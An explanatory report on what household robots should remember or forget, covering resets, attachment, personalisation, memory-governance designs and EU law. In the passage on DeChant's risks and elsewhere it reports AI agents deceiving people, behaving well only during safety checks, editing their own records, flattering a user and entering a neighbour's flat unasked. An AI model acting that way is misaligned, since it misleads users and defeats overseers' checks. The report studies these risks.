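The expected harm from forgetting a fact is roughly r × T × h, where r is the number of times a day the fact matters, T is the number of days until the robot has it again, and h is the average harm each time the robot acts without it. For the location of the plates, T is a few minutes and h is a late dinner. But if a robot that packs five school lunches a week loses the record of a child's nut allergy, and the parents take two weeks to notice, it will have packed ten lunches without knowing about the allergy. Most of them might contain no nuts, but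 one that does could put the child in hospital.

Safety facts tend to have a large T because the robot can't discover them by looking around. A child's allergy doesn't show until the child reacts, and a no-go area may look like any other room with an open door. People also tend to state such facts once, when the robot arrives, and then assume it knows them.

| What the robot has forgotten | How it can learn this again | What may happen first |
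| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the plates are | It opens the cupboards | Dinner is late |
| Which mug is the grandmother's | Someone corrects it | It brings the wrong mug |
| The child's nut allergy | Someone tells it | It packs a snack containing nuts |
| That it must stay out of the bathroom while she is washing | Someone tells it | It walks in and startles her on a wet floor |
| How steadily she usually walks | It watches her for weeks or months | It misses a gradual decline |

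The last row is different because the family can't replace the lost information. The parents can tell the robot again that the grandmother has poor balance, but they probably couldn't say how many seconds she took to cross the kitchen in March. If the robot has recorded this every day, it may detect that she is slowing down before anyone in the house does. After a reset, it would treat her slower walk as normal. Regular resets would make a decline over a year very hard to detect, because each new baseline would be slower than the one before.

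After a reset, a robot is also likely to relearn a person's preferences before the facts that should limit them. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that must decide whether to let someone with diabetes eat many ice lollies to show that a person's needs and preferences can conflict. The paper recommends that experts and users settle the right response together. A reset would make the conflict harder to see. If the person asked for a lolly every afternoon, the robot would relearn the preference within days, but the person might not mention the diabetes for months. Until then, the robot would act on the preference with no record of the risk.

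The family's own habits make the loss worse. The parents checked every lunch for nuts before the robot arrived, but they may have stopped after weeks of faultless lunches. Andriella and colleagues raise a similar worry about overworked healthcare staff, who may lose track of a patient's condition if they regularly leave care decisions to a robot. A robot that was never told about an allergy is in some ways safer than one that was told and forgot, because with the first, somebody is still checking. The danger is greatest if a scheduled reset wipes the robot's memory overnight and nobody in the house notices.

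A robot may retrieve the record of a child's allergy and still fail to use it. To pack the child's favourite lunch, it must use its memories of both the favourite and the allergy. In MEMENTO, even the best model failed more than a third of the tasks that needed two memories. Those tasks involved moving objects, not preparing food, and the models are old. Still, a family that avoids resets to protect the allergy record should also test whether the robot acts on it.

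### When a companion changes or disappears

Some owners would mind a reset for reasons unrelated to the robot's usefulness. The evidence comes mostly from cases in which a company shut down or altered a companion, since few people have yet lived with a household humanoid long enough to become attached to it.

Moxie was a robot companion sold to help children practise social skills. When its maker, Embodied, closed abruptly, parents posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend. The company sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown. A project called OpenMoxie let owners keep the robots running, but using it required programming skills that most families lacked.

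Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed a four-minute compilation of such videos to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's distress. They most often blamed the company, but many also named parents, developers and the government. They split almost evenly over whether the robot's service should have to continue after a closure. Those in favour suggested that developers should make the basic functions work without the company's servers, or release the software so that families could run it themselves. Some parents in the survey proposed a gradual phase-out, with a counsellor to help the children.

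The respondents were not the families concerned, and the researchers chose clips that showed distress, so the survey doesn't show how many children were upset or for how long. Moxie's shutdown also differed from a reset, because it left owners with a robot that no longer worked as it had, while a reset robot works perfectly but doesn't remember the child. It isn't obvious which a six-year-old would find harder.

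Better measurements for adults come from Replika, an app whose users talk with an AI companion that has no body. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever and rated how much they would mourn each one on a scale of 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Both groups came from online communities of Replika users, so the results describe committed users, many of whom regarded the app as a romantic partner.

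They also examined what happened when Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In 12,793 forum posts from January and February, negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to about 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Some users wrote of heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. An unrelated update that June produced no such rise in the proportion of negative posts. In March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

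Many Replika users saw the update as the loss of an intimate relationship. Most owners of a robot that folds laundry won't feel that kind of loss after a reset, but the grandmother in the example household might if she relies on the robot for company. A saved copy of the robot's memory would at least let the family reverse a reset, as Replika's users could reverse the update.

### Whether a wiped robot is the same robot

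Replika's update removed a kind of behaviour, and users reacted as though the companion they had known was gone. De Freitas and colleagues explain this reaction by identity continuity, the sense that a companion is still the same one. They cite research in which people judged that a change in morality or personality altered who someone was more than memory loss did. Studies of how people perceive loved ones with degenerative brain diseases found a similar pattern.

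If people judge robots in the same way, a wiped robot that keeps its voice, manners and sense of humour might still seem like the same robot, while one that keeps every memory but becomes curt after a software update might seem like a stranger. Changing a robot's manner would then do more damage than erasing its records. This matters for resets that also replace the model's weights, because new weights can change how the robot talks even if someone restores the family's notes.

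A robot that loses its memory may not be comparable to a person with amnesia, who usually still has a recognisable personality. Much of what an owner takes for the robot's personality may consist of memories, such as a nickname, a running joke, or the habit of asking about the owner's sister on Sundays. Without them, the robot may behave exactly like every other robot of the same model. The psychological research studied people, and *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* studied an app whose behaviour changed, so neither settles how owners would regard a robot that had lost its memory.

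The robot's body may help to preserve its identity, so people may feel that it is still their robot whatever has happened to its files. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with robots designed to help children read. The children outgrew the robots, but 18 of the families kept them, charged them and displayed them in places that mattered to the family.

That could make the forgetting more painful. Aschenbrenner and colleagues argue that a robot which never refers to past conversations seems indifferent, citing research showing that people take being forgotten as a sign that they don't matter. They also discuss the worry that a machine with a complete record has power over a person who naturally forgets. A reset reverses this imbalance, because the grandmother would remember their conversations while the robot, with the same face and voice, would ask her name.

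### When being known does harm

Some respondents in the Moxie survey did not think the children's relationship with the robot was worth preserving. They called the attachment unhealthy or compared it to an addiction, and said that children need other children more than they need a robot. On this view, the distress a reset causes is a sign that the robot had become too important. China has drafted limits on emotional dependence for similar reasons. Other respondents saw the shutdown as a lesson in coping with loss.

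*Responsible Personalisation* examines robots that build a model of a particular person and adapt to it. The paper grew out of workshops and debates among experts in robotics, psychology, law and other fields, and it reviews earlier research but reports no new experiment. Andriella and colleagues accept that such personalisation can improve learning, care and trust, but they argue that the same knowledge can weaken a person's autonomy and make manipulation easier.

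A robot's help can lead to a loss of autonomy. A robot learns that the grandmother finds it tiring to make tea, so it starts making the tea before she asks. She does less, loses confidence and eventually can't manage alone. Each step makes her day easier, so a robot designed to save effort or keep her satisfied would count it as a success. Andriella and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure whether people keep their skills and still make their own decisions. They also mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal that many homes use to comfort people with dementia.

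They define manipulation as influence that exploits how a person thinks or feels to serve the system's or designer's aims instead of the person's own. It need not be deliberate. If a robot learns that the grandmother talks longer when it agrees with her, and its software rewards long conversations, it may come to agree with everything. A rehabilitation robot might learn to skip the exercises she dislikes. The longer the robot remembers her reactions, the better it can become at manipulating her. A robot's body may add to the effect, since some studies have found that people trust and obey a robot in the room more readily than the same software on a screen.

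A robot's model of a person can also limit what that person gets to do. If the robot decides early on that the grandmother can't follow complicated instructions, it will give her only simple ones and never see her manage anything harder. Its predictions will then look accurate, and it will grow more confident in them. Andriella and colleagues describe retiring or resetting such models as a way to protect against bias as well as to protect privacy, particularly when someone might reuse a robot's learned model with another person. This argument for forgetting holds even if the robot has done nothing dangerous.

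A full wipe would interrupt the cycle, but it would also erase the allergy record and the map. Andriella and colleagues suggest that a robot should sometimes try something new or ask whether an old assumption still holds, which would give the grandmother a chance to correct it. They add that surprises can distress some people, including some autistic children, so the changes may need to be gradual and agreed with a carer. Selective forgetting while the robot is in use could serve the same purpose.

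Erasing the robot's memory also doesn't reverse what has happened to the person. If the grandmother no longer makes her own tea, a reset robot will have no record that she relies on it to do so, and she may go without. Andriella and colleagues warn that withdrawing a robot abruptly can leave someone without abilities or confidence they used to have, and they regard helping that person become independent again as an ethical requirement. For the grandmother, that might mean spending a few weeks boiling the kettle herself while the robot fetches the cups, before anyone erases its memory.

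## Which learned information can persist

A reset should keep some of what a robot has learned, such as the record of the nut allergy, and erase other things, such as the rule about stumbles. The family needs a way to tell which memories to keep and which to erase before one of them leads to an accident.

### DeChant's risks and principles

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) sets out four risks and four principles for AI agents that remember what they have done. Several of the paper's examples involve household robots, but it reports no experiments.

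One risk of persistent memory is deception, because an agent has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people to mislead them over several days. DeChant cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for notes.

A robot may also retain information that people don't want it to keep. One resident could use its memories to spy on another, a company could collect commercially valuable information from them, and a government could demand its memories or read them in secret.

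Memory can improve an agent's awareness of its own situation. An agent that remembers past safety checks might work out when they happen or what they contain, and then behave well only during the checks.

Finally, memory makes a robot's behaviour unpredictable, because nobody can know before delivery what it will experience or which experiences it will draw on later. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Its memory of the event is accurate and not especially private, but the robot doesn't understand that the owner asked permission. When someone asks it to bake cookies, it enters the neighbour's flat by itself.

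DeChant proposes principles to address these risks. People should be able to read an agent's memories directly, as text or images, or through reliable summaries and answers to questions such as "what was different this time?" Users should be able to delete memories and add new ones, which could, for example, describe a past mistake so that the agent recognises the start of a similar one. People should also be able to detach memories from the rest of the system, which is a reason not to spread them through a model's weights. Agents should not edit their own memories, because an agent rewarded for good results might find it easier to change the record than to improve.

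DeChant acknowledges that letting users edit memories is in tension with forbidding agents to edit them. The conflict is sharper in a home, where most people would delete a memory by telling the robot to forget it, which requires the robot to edit its own memory. Many designs also break the rule against self-editing every night, when a language model rewrites the robot's notes. A manufacturer could reduce the conflict by letting the robot add records but leaving deletion to separate software that acts only on a person's request.

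### Five criteria for keeping a memory

These principles mostly concern the form of a memory. The rule about stumbles satisfies nearly all of them, because it is a line of text that a parent can read, delete and separate from everything else. To catch it, we also have to ask what a memory makes the robot do, whether anyone can find out if it is right, and what would happen if the wrong person saw it. That gives five criteria:

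1. A person can read the record.
2. Its effect on the robot's actions is bounded.
3. Someone can remove it without removing anything else.
4. Someone can check it against the world.
5. Its exposure would do limited harm.

The readability requirement comes directly from DeChant. It offers little protection by itself, because experiments with coding agents found that a note's wording poorly predicts the harm it will do.

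A memory has a bounded effect if the software uses it for only a few kinds of decision and the worst resulting mistake is tolerable. A record of the scissors' location affects only where the robot looks for them. But if a language model reads a note alongside every request, the note can influence how the robot responds to any of them.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) measured this influence in 18 language models. The researchers gave each model about ten facts about a user and then asked it a question. In 200 tests, some of the facts came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. These facts distorted the median model's answer in 53% of the tests. In another 200 tests, the right answer did not depend on the user's beliefs or identity, but the median model slanted its answer to suit them in 97%. The researchers had searched for combinations of facts and questions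 that cause these errors, so the rates in ordinary conversations would be lower. They tested only chat, but a robot's planner that reads its owner's preferences before every task could make the same mistakes.

Removing one memory also means removing whatever the software derived from it, which may be a lot. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that the model writes most of the entries in a typical agent's memory, basing new entries partly on old ones. In one test, a model produced 967 entries from 2,795 turns of conversation. The paper also reports that mem0, a widely used memory program for agents, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

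In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary can retain information after its source is deleted. They gave an agent a private code, built a summary of its memory, and then deleted the message containing the code. A single direct question still recovered the code from a small model in about two thirds of cases. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the message, they recovered nothing. This repair requires a complete record of which sources each summary drew on, which their software had kept.

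The robot can check some memories with its own sensors, such as whether a mug is in the cupboard. It has to ask a person about others, such as an allergy. A note that the grandmother "gets confused easily" is hard to check either way, because nobody in the family could easily say what would prove or disprove it.

The harm from exposing a memory depends on what else the viewer can see. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites research showing that combining signals from several images supports a much more detailed profile of a person than one image does. A manufacturer therefore has to judge a robot's stored memories as a whole, even if each one looks innocent.

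A memory can be worth keeping even if it fails some tests. An allergy record reveals something about a child's health, but its value easily outweighs that privacy concern. Keeping a memory with unbounded effects is harder to justify, especially if nobody can check it, because the family may discover an error only from its consequences.

### Applying the criteria

The table applies the criteria to a typical robot that keeps most of what it learns in files. The ratings are judgements, and a different design could change several of them.

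| Information | Readable? | Bounded effect? | Removable alone? | Checkable? | Harm if exposed | Sensible default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map | Yes, as a floor plan | Yes | Yes | By driving around | Moderate | Keep until the household moves |
| Object sightings | Yes, but there are thousands | Mostly | Single entries, but not the pattern | By looking | High in bulk | Keep a reduced version |
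| Confirmed safety facts | Yes | Yes, if they can only add caution | Yes, if the software tracks copies | By asking | Moderate to high | Keep through resets |
| Stated preferences | Yes | Only with the circumstances attached | Usually | By asking | Usually low | Keep, and ask again occasionally |
| Inferred traits | Sometimes | No | No, because the evidence remains | Seldom | High | Ask the person or discard |
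| Language-model summaries | Yes | No | Seldom | Only against the original records | Moderate to high | Rebuild from those records |
| Learned routines | If in written form | No | If in written form | Only by testing | Low to moderate | Keep after a test and approval |
| Changed weights | No | No | Only if in a separate adapter | Only by testing | Hard to tell | Return to a tested version |
| Recordings | Yes, by watching them | Yes, until software processes them again | The file, but not what software derived from it | They are the evidence | Very high | Delete soon |

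The map is the easiest learned information to justify keeping. If it is wrong, the robot takes a bad route or stops in front of a wardrobe, but its obstacle sensors still work. The floor plan could help a burglar, so the map should stay on the robot where possible.

Confirmed safety facts should have the strongest protection. A parent should confirm each one, and the record should include the parent's name and the date, so that people can tell it from something the software guessed. If the software may use the record only to make the robot more careful, a mistake does limited harm. For example, a child wrongly recorded as having an allergy would miss a snack. Extra caution can still cause problems, however, because needless alerts led the parents to dismiss the robot's warnings.

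Stated preferences are nearly as easy to keep if the robot also stores when they apply. If someone says "be quick with the laundry this morning", the robot should keep the words "this morning". It should also record whether a person asked it to remember something or the software decided to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined donated ChatGPT histories and found that users had initiated only 4.1% of the stored memories, while ChatGPT had chosen to save the rest. If a household robot works the same way, a list labelled "your preferences" may contain very little that anyone asked it to keep.

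Summaries are a useful index to a robot's raw records, but keeping only the summaries is risky. In a study of repeated rewriting by Zhang and colleagues, models that could choose between keeping raw records and summarising them mostly kept the records, and they solved twice as many puzzles as models that had to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that raw records can't grow for ever, but a robot that still has them can replace a bad summary.

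Learned routines have a similar weakness, and more experience doesn't necessarily improve them. In an online shopping test in the same study, a model with a memory of distilled routines scored 0.64 after eight examples but only 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory. A routine should therefore survive a reset only if it passes a test in its current form. An earlier good result is not enough, because the software may have rewritten the routine since then.

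Changed weights fail almost every criterion. Even if they are stored in a separate adapter that the manufacturer can delete, nobody can read what the adapter contains.

Recordings are dangerous to keep because they are readable and detailed. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) lists health, religious beliefs, political leanings and sexual orientation among the traits that observers may infer from personal images and videos. A few days' delay before deletion would give the family time to investigate a missed alert. Keeping recordings for months mainly benefits whoever wants to train models on them.

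### Sightings that help the robot and reveal the household

The hardest decision is whether to keep object sightings. They helped the robot more than written summaries did in Wang and Srivastava's recurring-illness experiment, but each observation recorded the time, the exact location of every object in the room, and the names of the residents there. A few weeks of these records would show who sleeps where, who stays at home all day, and who has stopped leaving the bedroom. Wang and Srivastava note that a language model can use common sense to guess from a glass by the bed that someone is unwell, and an outsider who read the records could make the same guess.

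If a resident tells the robot about an illness and later asks it to forget, deleting that statement doesn't solve the problem, because the robot may still be able to infer the illness from other things it remembers. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar request on chat assistants. The researchers wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, each with a statement of the secret and a trail of ordinary messages, such as a booking or a dinner, that implied it only in combination. After they deleted the statement and everything derived from it, a model that received the remaining evidence could still work out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. They then had a language model choose ten more messages to delete. Ten deletions would have been enough to remove the whole trail, but the secret remained recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases.

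The assistants themselves often failed to answer when asked about the secret, because their search didn't find the scattered evidence. A resident who checked a deletion by asking the robot, "Do you know whether I've been ill?" could therefore get a reassuring answer while the evidence was still in the file. *MemCut* used trails designed to contain enough evidence to infer the secret, and a real home might leave a weaker one.

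A better approach is to store less from the start. In Wang and Srivastava's experiment, the list of rooms where objects were last seen didn't need residents' names, exact spots or a history of times, yet its accuracy was not reliably different from that of the language models that read the full history. A robot that kept only this list would still reveal that a glass had once been in the bedroom, but not that it had stood by the bed for ten days while its owner stayed at home. The result comes from simulated homes and concerns only finding things. Questions such as "When did I last take my tablets?" need times, so the family might choose to keep them for the medicine cabinet but not for the bedroom.

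### An inferred diagnosis

Over several months, the robot might notice that the grandmother walks more slowly, repeats questions and leaves the kettle in odd places. Its software could combine these observations into a note that she probably has dementia.

The note might protect her by leading the robot to check the stove more often or suggest that she see a doctor, and an early visit might help. But the robot can't confirm the diagnosis, and she might be slow because of a sore hip and forgetful because of a new medicine. A wrong note could also affect the robot's other tasks. As the *PersistBench* results suggest, a planner that reads "probably has dementia" may start to simplify its answers about the television schedule, or stop believing her when she says she has already eaten. If a visitor or an insurer learned of the note, correcting it later would do little to repair the damage.

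The robot could keep the observations and the precaution without the diagnosis. It could store her walking times and the instruction "check the stove after she cooks", then tell her that she has been walking more slowly since March and let her decide what to do. This loses little protection, because the robot still acts on the precaution. The privacy problem remains, since someone who read the walking times and the precaution might reach the same conclusion as the software.

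The robot also has to decide whom to tell. The grandmother's son may want to know, and she may not want him to. *MEMORA* recommends that systems with long-term memories of particular people let each person inspect and delete their own, restrict who else has access, and avoid sharing one person's memories with other users. That suits adults who can manage their own affairs, but if the grandmother's memory really is failing, she may delete the evidence and forget that she did. The family would do better to agree with her in advance on who may see what.

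### The shortcut past the stairs

The robot's faster route from the kitchen to the laundry seems to satisfy all five criteria. A parent can see it on the map, it changes only one journey, and deleting it affects nothing else. The robot can confirm that the corridor is clear by driving along it, and nobody would care if the route became public. A family reviewing the robot's memory after 90 days would almost certainly keep the route.

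In the hurried laundry example, the shortcut becomes dangerous when the grandmother is on the stairs. The robot learned it on trips when the stairs were empty, but the stored path doesn't include that condition. The shortcut's effects were limited only when the stairs were empty.

Some checks therefore have to happen when the robot acts, in addition to any review of its memory. The robot could store the route with the condition "only when nobody is on the stairs" and check the stairs before each trip. A manufacturer could also limit the robot's speed near any staircase, whatever route it has learned. The speed limit is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing this shortcut.

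### PHILIA: keeping stored text away from the motors

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* describes PHILIA, a system that places such checks between memory and movement. In PHILIA, an assistant talks to people and plans, and separate software on each robot moves its body.

The assistant stores lasting facts, preferences and instructions in text files, and daily events in dated notes. If a user who has said they prefer sugar-free drinks later asks for afternoon tea, the assistant searches its files, finds the preference and reads only the relevant lines. It queries the robot about what is on the table and makes a plan that takes both into account. It then sends the robot a structured request, which must match a skill the robot has listed as available.

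Before sending the request, the software checks that the user has permission, that anyone who needs to confirm the action has done so, and that the robot is ready (for example, that it knows its position). Each robot can run only one movement action at a time, and a person can stop that action. The robot's own software then handles vision, navigation and split-second safety checks, and stored text never controls a motor. This separation also helps with privacy, because the assistant receives the names of places but not the robot's detailed map.

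This limits how the robot moves, but does much less to limit what it chooses to do. A request to put a peanut bar in the lunchbox could pass every check the paper describes, since the bar is within reach and the parent has permission to ask. The rule about stumbles would not be checked at all, because it tells the robot to do nothing, so the assistant never sends the software a request.

The published tests don't cover memory safety. The Astribot Team measured whether the assistant correctly routed 483 spoken or written requests in Chinese and English. The larger models picked the correct skill for 89% to 94% of the requests meant for a robot. The evidence on memory consists of demonstrations, such as one in which a robot used a stored preference for sandwiches and espresso at breakfast.

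### H²-EMV: learning from users what to forget

*Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia et al., 2026) presents H²-EMV, a memory system for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 that gradually forgets old events unless the user has shown that they matter.

The system arranges the robot's experience as a tree. Single moments are at the bottom, with events, goals and broader summaries above them. Every entry has an expiry time:

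τ = t_end + Δt × γ

Here t_end is the moment the event ended and Δt is the default lifetime, for example 15 minutes for a raw observation and one day for a completed goal. The factor γ is 1 up to the level of goals and doubles at each higher level, so broad summaries last longer than details.

When an entry expires, a language model reads it together with a list of plain-language rules, such as "always retain the exact time when you encounter a valuable item". The model returns a relevance score α, and the system extends the expiry time by α × Δt. If Δt is one day, an entry recording that the robot finished loading the dishwasher at six on Monday evening would first expire at six on Tuesday. A score of 3 would then keep it until Friday, while a score of 0 would let it expire. The model can also mark an entry to be kept permanently.

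The rules come from users. If a user asks about an event the robot has forgotten, the robot says so, and the user can reply, "You should always remember which object you load into the dishwasher." A language model then adds this as a new rule or merges it with an existing one.

Bärmann and colleagues report that H²-EMV reduced memory size by 45% and the computation needed to answer a question by 35%, compared with their older system, which never forgets. They also report that accuracy rose by 70% in a second round of questions, from 20% of answers correct to 34%. These figures match their tests on short histories, each made of five simulated household episodes. The first question always came after the relevant details had passed their default lifetime, so the robot was likely to fail it. The researchers then told the robot to remember that kind of event and later asked about a similar one.

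| Test | H²-EMV, correct in first and second round | Older system, correct in first and second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, 5 episodes | 20%, then 34% | 58%, then 44% |
| Simulated, 25 episodes | 14%, then 20% | 42%, then 22% |
| Recordings from ARMAR-7 | 12%, then 20% | 32%, then 44% |

The older system gave more correct answers in every test, although its lead almost disappeared in the second round of the long simulated histories. In that round, H²-EMV's memory was less than half the size of the older system's, but on recordings from the real robot it was only about 11% smaller. H²-EMV also needs more computation overall because it uses a language model to maintain the tree and select what to forget, but much of that work can run at night.

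Even after the researchers had told the robot to remember something, the detailed records needed for the second question were missing in 64% of cases with short histories and 80% with long ones. This result is less prominent but matters more for a household. Sometimes a summary contained the answer anyway, which may be good enough for dishwasher loads, but relying on that for an allergy would be reckless. The learning process also starts with a failure, because the family discovers what the robot has forgotten only by asking about it. Safety facts should therefore stay on the protected list, outside any system of this kind.

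The system replaces a forgotten entry with a placeholder that keeps the time and the first line of the entry's summary. It hides that line when answering questions but still uses it to write other summaries, so forgetting an entry doesn't erase it for privacy purposes. DeChant would presumably also object that a language model decides what to delete, although people can read and correct its rules. Bärmann and colleagues leave open what the robot should do when users disagree about what matters, which would happen in most families.

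### SSGM: checking memories before storing or using them

Lam and colleagues, who described semantic and procedural drift, propose a safeguard called the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework, which places a layer of checking software between an agent and its memory.

Before the agent stores an update, the software compares it with a set of protected core facts and rejects it if it contradicts any of them. For example, if the core facts include the child's nut allergy, the agent can't store "the child can eat anything".

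When the agent wants to use a memory, the software checks where the memory came from, whether the person making the request has permission to see it, and whether it is fresh enough. Freshness follows a decay curve:

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Δτ is the time since the agent last used the memory, η sets how quickly memories fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The software ignores any memory whose score w falls below a threshold.

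SSGM also keeps an editable memory, which the agent works from, and a separate log of raw events, which can only be added to. The software periodically corrects the memory against the log, which Lam and colleagues argue limits drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the error after T updates could reach T × ε. With a correction every N updates, it stays around N × ε however long the agent runs. After 90 days, a robot that revises its notes nightly and corrects them weekly would have up to about seven nights' worth of error instead of 90 nights' worth. The limit depends on each correction removing nearly all the accumulated error, which nobody has shown for household memories.

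Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual design. They did not test any of it, but they list hypotheses for others to test. They expect the checks to slow the agent down, and they warn that strict checking could reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

The design has further gaps when applied to the example household. The software would store "Stay silent when she says she is fine" because it doesn't contradict the fact that the grandmother has poor balance. The check would reject it only if a parent had added "send an alert after every stumble" to the core facts. The freshness filter could hide the allergy record after a long holiday, since with η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory unused for 60 days scores only 0.14. If a babysitter without access to the child's medical details asks for a snack, the permission check could keep the allergy record out of the plan. The robot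 needs to act on that record whoever is asking, even if it doesn't explain why it chose the rice cakes.

The log protects against drift because neither the agent nor anyone else can alter it, but this also means it would preserve every event that a resident had asked the robot to erase. The next correction could then bring the erased information back into the working memory.

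## What the law requires to be kept and erased

A European regulation will soon require manufacturers to let users erase everything on a robot, which supports a resident who wants an event erased from its log. Another will require some robots to keep a record of their safety decisions for a year, which supports an investigator who wants a log that nobody can alter. Neither requires anyone to erase a robot's memory on a schedule.

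### The erase function

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products that contain software and connect to other devices, including almost every household robot. Annex I requires a secure default configuration, with "the possibility to reset the product to its original state". Users must also be able to "securely and easily remove on a permanent basis all data and settings".

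A reset could meet the first requirement but fail the second, as it did on the smart speakers that kept Wi-Fi passwords after a factory reset.

The Act treats a manufacturer's server as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The erase function should therefore delete household notes that the robot looks up on a server. It probably does not have to delete recordings that the manufacturer keeps only to train future models, because the robot works without them.

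These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They cover a robot placed on the market before then only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so a robot sold in 2026 may never need a compliant erase function. Breaches can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For most products, manufacturers check and declare their own compliance. The Act requires a stricter assessment for some "important" products, including general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, baby monitors and alarm systems. The list does not name humanoid robots. How regulators classify a robot with a built-in assistant may therefore affect whether anyone outside the company tests its erase function.

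The Act doesn't require selective deletion. A manufacturer could comply with a single button that erases the record of the child's allergy along with everything else. The manufacturer could also offer a milder reset that keeps a protected list of safety facts, as long as the full erasure deletes that list too.

### Personal data and the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data that identifies someone only for as long as the purpose it is used for requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so a manufacturer has to justify a period for each kind of data. It can easily justify keeping a floor plan while the family uses the robot, but would have more difficulty justifying years of living-room video kept in case it proves useful for training.

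People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them, for example if it no longer needs the data or they have withdrawn their consent. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which would include the allergy record and a note that the grandmother probably has dementia.

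The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. If a robot stores all its notes on the device and only the family uses them, the family may have no GDPR duties, and the manufacturer may never handle the notes. The GDPR therefore matters mainly for data that leaves the house, including the training recordings that the Cyber Resilience Act's erase function may not delete.

### Limits on what a robot may learn

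The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, addresses learning more directly. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires manufacturers to prevent the machine or its operators from changing its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's guidance on humanoids.

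Further duties apply to machines whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. A robot that changes its behaviour by reading its own notes seems to qualify, even if its weights are frozen. The manufacturer could define the movement space as the owner's home, which would help prevent cases like DeChant's example of a robot that enters a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar.

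Scheduled erasure alone would not satisfy these requirements. The regulation requires the manufacturer to prevent a robot from adopting a dangerous rule, and a robot that did adopt one could follow it for weeks before the next reset. A reset could also cause a breach if it erased the boundaries that kept the robot inside the home. After such a reset, the robot should stay still until someone sets the boundaries again.

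The regulation fits the shortcut past the stairs better than the rule about stumbles. Machinery law is mainly concerned with hazards that machines create, such as a robot carrying a basket past someone on the stairs. When the robot stays silent after a stumble, the danger comes from the grandmother's poor balance. A lawyer could argue that the fall alert is a "safety function", which the regulation defines as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. But a manufacturer could reply that the alert is a convenience and that the risk existed before the robot arrived.

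The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine to record data on how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. A separate log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must stay available for five years after each upload. Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies, so a manufacturer could not rely on these requirements to collect training data.

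### Is a humanoid a household appliance?

This matters for a home robot only if the Machinery Regulation applies to it. Article 2 excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so a home humanoid with Wi-Fi is excluded if it counts as a household appliance, a term the regulation doesn't define.

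A robot vacuum easily fits the description of a domestic appliance. A humanoid sold to fold laundry and load the dishwasher also does an appliance's work in a home, which favours excluding it from the rules on self-evolving machines. However, it also walks around among people, lifts things and takes on tasks that nobody listed in advance. The rules address those risks, and it would be odd to exempt the machines that operate closest to children and frail adults. The manufacturer may also sell the same model to care homes, which would make it harder to call it a domestic appliance.

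Legal commentary does not settle whether the regulation covers household robots. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) concludes that robots count as machinery unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for household appliances. The law firm Osborne Clarke's overview, *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), treats the regulation as binding on makers of consumer robots but does not discuss the exclusion.

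AiMOGA, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, says that its Mornine humanoid has certificates under both the machinery and the radio equipment rules (Francis, 2025, *AiMOGA humanoid robot becomes first to achieve European certification*). This shows that a manufacturer can treat a humanoid as machinery, but not that robots sold only to families must meet the same rules. Until a court or the European Commission decides whether they must, a cautious manufacturer would keep the records.

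An excluded robot would still have to meet the EU's general product safety rules. Osborne Clarke explains that these rules require manufacturers to monitor safety continuously and correct problems. This requirement gives manufacturers a reason to keep some records but doesn't impose the one-year period.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act originally imposed obligations on high-risk AI in machinery in addition to the machinery rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, AI in machinery now has to meet only that sector's safety rules, which must offer equivalent protection. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate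 assessment under the AI Act.

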